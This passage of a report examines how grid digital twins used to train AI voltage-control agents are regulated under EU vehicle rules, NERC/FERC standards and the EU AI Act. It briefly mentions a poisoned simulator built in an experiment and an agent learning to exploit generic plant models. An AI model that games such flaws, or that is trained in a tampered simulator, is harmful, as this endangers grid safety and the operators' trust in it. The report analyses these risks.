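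The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, requires a credibility assessment of the whole chain of simulation tools. The manufacturer must document the tools' capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose, including details such as the origin of the input data, software version management, staff experience and the uncertainty in the results. An approval authority then assesses the case, so the simulator is not evaluated only by the company that built it.

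A grid regulator could copy much of this. It could require a statement of scope for each kind of event, such as "valid for the loss of any one line at voltages between 0.98 and 1.05", along with the physical measurements that support it. It could also require an outside body to check the file.

Other parts would not carry over to a one-of-a-kind grid:

- **Copies.** A manufacturer can crash or overload one car and apply the result to thousands of others of the same type. There is no spare copy of the Iberian grid.
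- **Test tracks.** Engineers can stage an emergency stop repeatedly on a closed track. Grid operators can test single devices that way, but they can't stage a regional collapse to see whether the twin predicts it.
- **A fixed design.** An approval applies to a defined type of vehicle. A grid's layout changes with every switching operation, and its equipment changes with every new plant.
- **Knowledge of the parts.** A carmaker can demand data from its suppliers before it builds the car. A grid operator depends on the owners of plants that are already connected, many of whom had trouble finding their own settings when NERC asked.
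- **A safe stop.** An automated car that meets an unfamiliar situation can usually slow down and stop. A grid has to keep supplying power while someone works out what went wrong.

The difference is smaller for mass-produced components such as inverters and relays, because a laboratory could test one unit and validate its model for all others with the same hardware, firmware and settings.

### Binding rules for grid models in North America

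Binding rules have followed NERC's voluntary alert of May 2025. NERC writes reliability standards, which become enforceable in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), published in February, approved several standards, three of which matter most for twins.

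**MOD-032-2** requires owners and other companies to supply the data from which planners build their models. The order counts 1,834 generator owners.

MOD-026-2 requires generator owners, and transmission owners with certain equipment, to give planners verified and validated models of how their equipment responds over time. The owners must also report changes to a model or its parameters. According to GE Vernova, an equipment manufacturer, the standard became mandatory on 1 April 2026.

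MOD-033-3 requires each planning coordinator, the body responsible for the model of its part of the grid, to compare that model with the grid's actual behavior at least once every 24 calendar months. The comparison must cover both the settled power flows and the response to a local disturbance. Grid operators must supply the measurements.

The comparison with a disturbance is especially valuable because steady-state voltages show little about trip settings. But one local event in two years may not test an agent's intended operating range, for instance if it occurs when the voltage is 1.03 per unit. The previous version of MOD-033 also left each coordinator to write its own guidelines on how large a difference was unacceptable.

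FERC also approved two definitions. One is of *model validation*, the process of comparing simulation results with measurements to see how closely they match. This is looser than the definition used so far, which requires measurements that were not used in calibration. Under FERC's definition, the revised model of the 1996 outage would count as validated by the same recording that engineers had used to revise it.

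*Model verification* means confirming a model's structure and parameters by reviewing documentation of the equipment's design and settings. Its value depends on how accurate the documents are, which is a concern given the mismatches NERC found. A file exported from the relay last week is good evidence, but a report from the plant's construction may be years out of date.

The main dispute over MOD-026-2 concerned electromagnetic transient (EMT) models, which simulate the fast electrical behaviour that simpler models leave out. Owners of inverter-based plants must supply one, but existing plants are exempt if their manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six grid operators, including ISO New England, objected to the exemption, arguing that planners know less about these plants than the owners do and could not accurately assess grids with many inverters without the models.

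NERC replied that owners would have to deliberately stress their plants to learn how they respond to large disturbances, which could endanger the grid. It proposed using generic models with parameters from similar plants. FERC accepted the proposal, partly because it expects few plants to qualify and owners must document that support has ended. The decision is understandable, but an agent could learn to exploit a generic model with a typical trip setting. Anyone who builds a twin from these files should mark the generic models and keep the agent away from conditions in which they matter.

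Owners and planners must meet these standards whether or not anyone trains AI on the resulting models. The standards improve the models used to build a digital twin, but meeting them does not show that a particular agent is safe.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI rather than the simulation of the plant. It places duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

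Those duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for this category. Legislators postponed it partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management. Providers that comply with a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the duties it covers, but they cannot yet rely on this presumption for accuracy or robustness.

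It is uncertain whether the Act would cover a voltage agent. According to the preamble of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation do not count, and the provider determines the intended purpose. An agent that only cuts line losses would probably not be covered. The Zhangjiagang agent also had to correct voltage violations, so the provider of a similar agent in Europe could have difficulty claiming that it was intended solely for optimisation.

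The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are meant to help with such cases but are not binding. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The draft examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* leave the boundary between high-risk and other systems unclear. *Critical Infrastructure* lists as high-risk both AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly and AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability. But it lists AI that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check as not high-risk. None of the electricity examples concerns voltage control.

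McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft, adds the condition that the organisation using the AI must be one its government has designated as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining an agent twice a week, as the Zhangjiagang team did, would count as a significant change.

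For covered systems, Article 9 of the Act requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider set in advance. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the article does not fix their values. *Article 15*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, guard against tampering with training data or pre-trained components.

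Article 15 does not mention simulation, so a provider could declare an accuracy of 99.41% measured entirely in a twin, and a buyer would have to ask how it was measured. A poisoned simulator of the kind that Rathbun and colleagues built does not clearly fit the listed attacks, because it is neither a fixed set of data nor a pre-trained component. The article's general requirement of resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses may cover it, but the outsider in that experiment was the simulator's supplier. For infrastructure, the Act also lets providers assess their own compliance, without the outside approval that vehicle makers need.

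### Responsibility after the plant changes

The National Academies concluded in their report, first released in December 2023, that validation of a twin must be continual and adapt to changes in the physical system, the twin's models, the data and the decision at hand. They found that traditional validation methods do not address all the problems twins raise, and recommended that US agencies make validation integral to new twin programmes.

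The work that followed was mostly research. In 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a funding programme on the mathematical foundations of digital twins, and the US government asked for comments on a national research plan that covered validation. When NIST published its report in February 2025, test methods had still not been chosen. The table shows how far the documents make anyone responsible for the continuing work.

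| Document | Binding? | Whom it covers | Subject | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voas and colleagues (NIST) | No | Standards bodies and builders of twins | Twins | Twin and plant should be synchronised, but no particular party is responsible |
| CISA and partners | No | Infrastructure operators | AI | Operators should revalidate and update the AI |
| NASA-STD-7009 | On NASA programmes that adopt it | NASA and its contractors | Simulation models | The project reassesses the model for its new use |
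| ASME V&V 40 | Only if a contract or regulator requires it | Makers of medical devices | Simulation models | The user reassesses the model for its new context |
| UN and EU vehicle rules | Yes | Vehicle manufacturers | Automated driving and its simulators | The manufacturer answers for changes to the vehicle and the tools |
| NERC standards | Yes | Grid owners, planners and operators | Simulation models | Owners report model changes, and coordinators compare models with reality every 24 months |
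| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for infrastructure | Providers and users of high-risk AI | AI | Providers reassess an AI system that has changed substantially, and users monitor its operation |

If the owner of a solar plant installs firmware that resets the trip threshold from 1.10 to 1.06, NERC's standards require the owner to report the changed model to the transmission planner. The standard that MOD-026-2 replaced allowed 180 days to report a change to a plant's voltage controls. With the same delay, an agent acting every five minutes could make 51,840 decisions based on training in an outdated twin.

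Even a report sent promptly goes to the planner, who has no duty under these standards to pass it to whoever trains the agent. The agent's provider has changed nothing, so there has been no substantial modification as the AI Act defines it. The utility using the agent must monitor it but will see nothing unusual until the voltage reaches 1.06.

An operator can close much of this gap by contract. The contract can name one person responsible for the twin's validity and require plant owners to give notice before they change firmware or protection settings. Under the contract, each notice can also automatically suspend the agent's authority until someone has read the new settings from the device, corrected the twin and repeated the affected tests.
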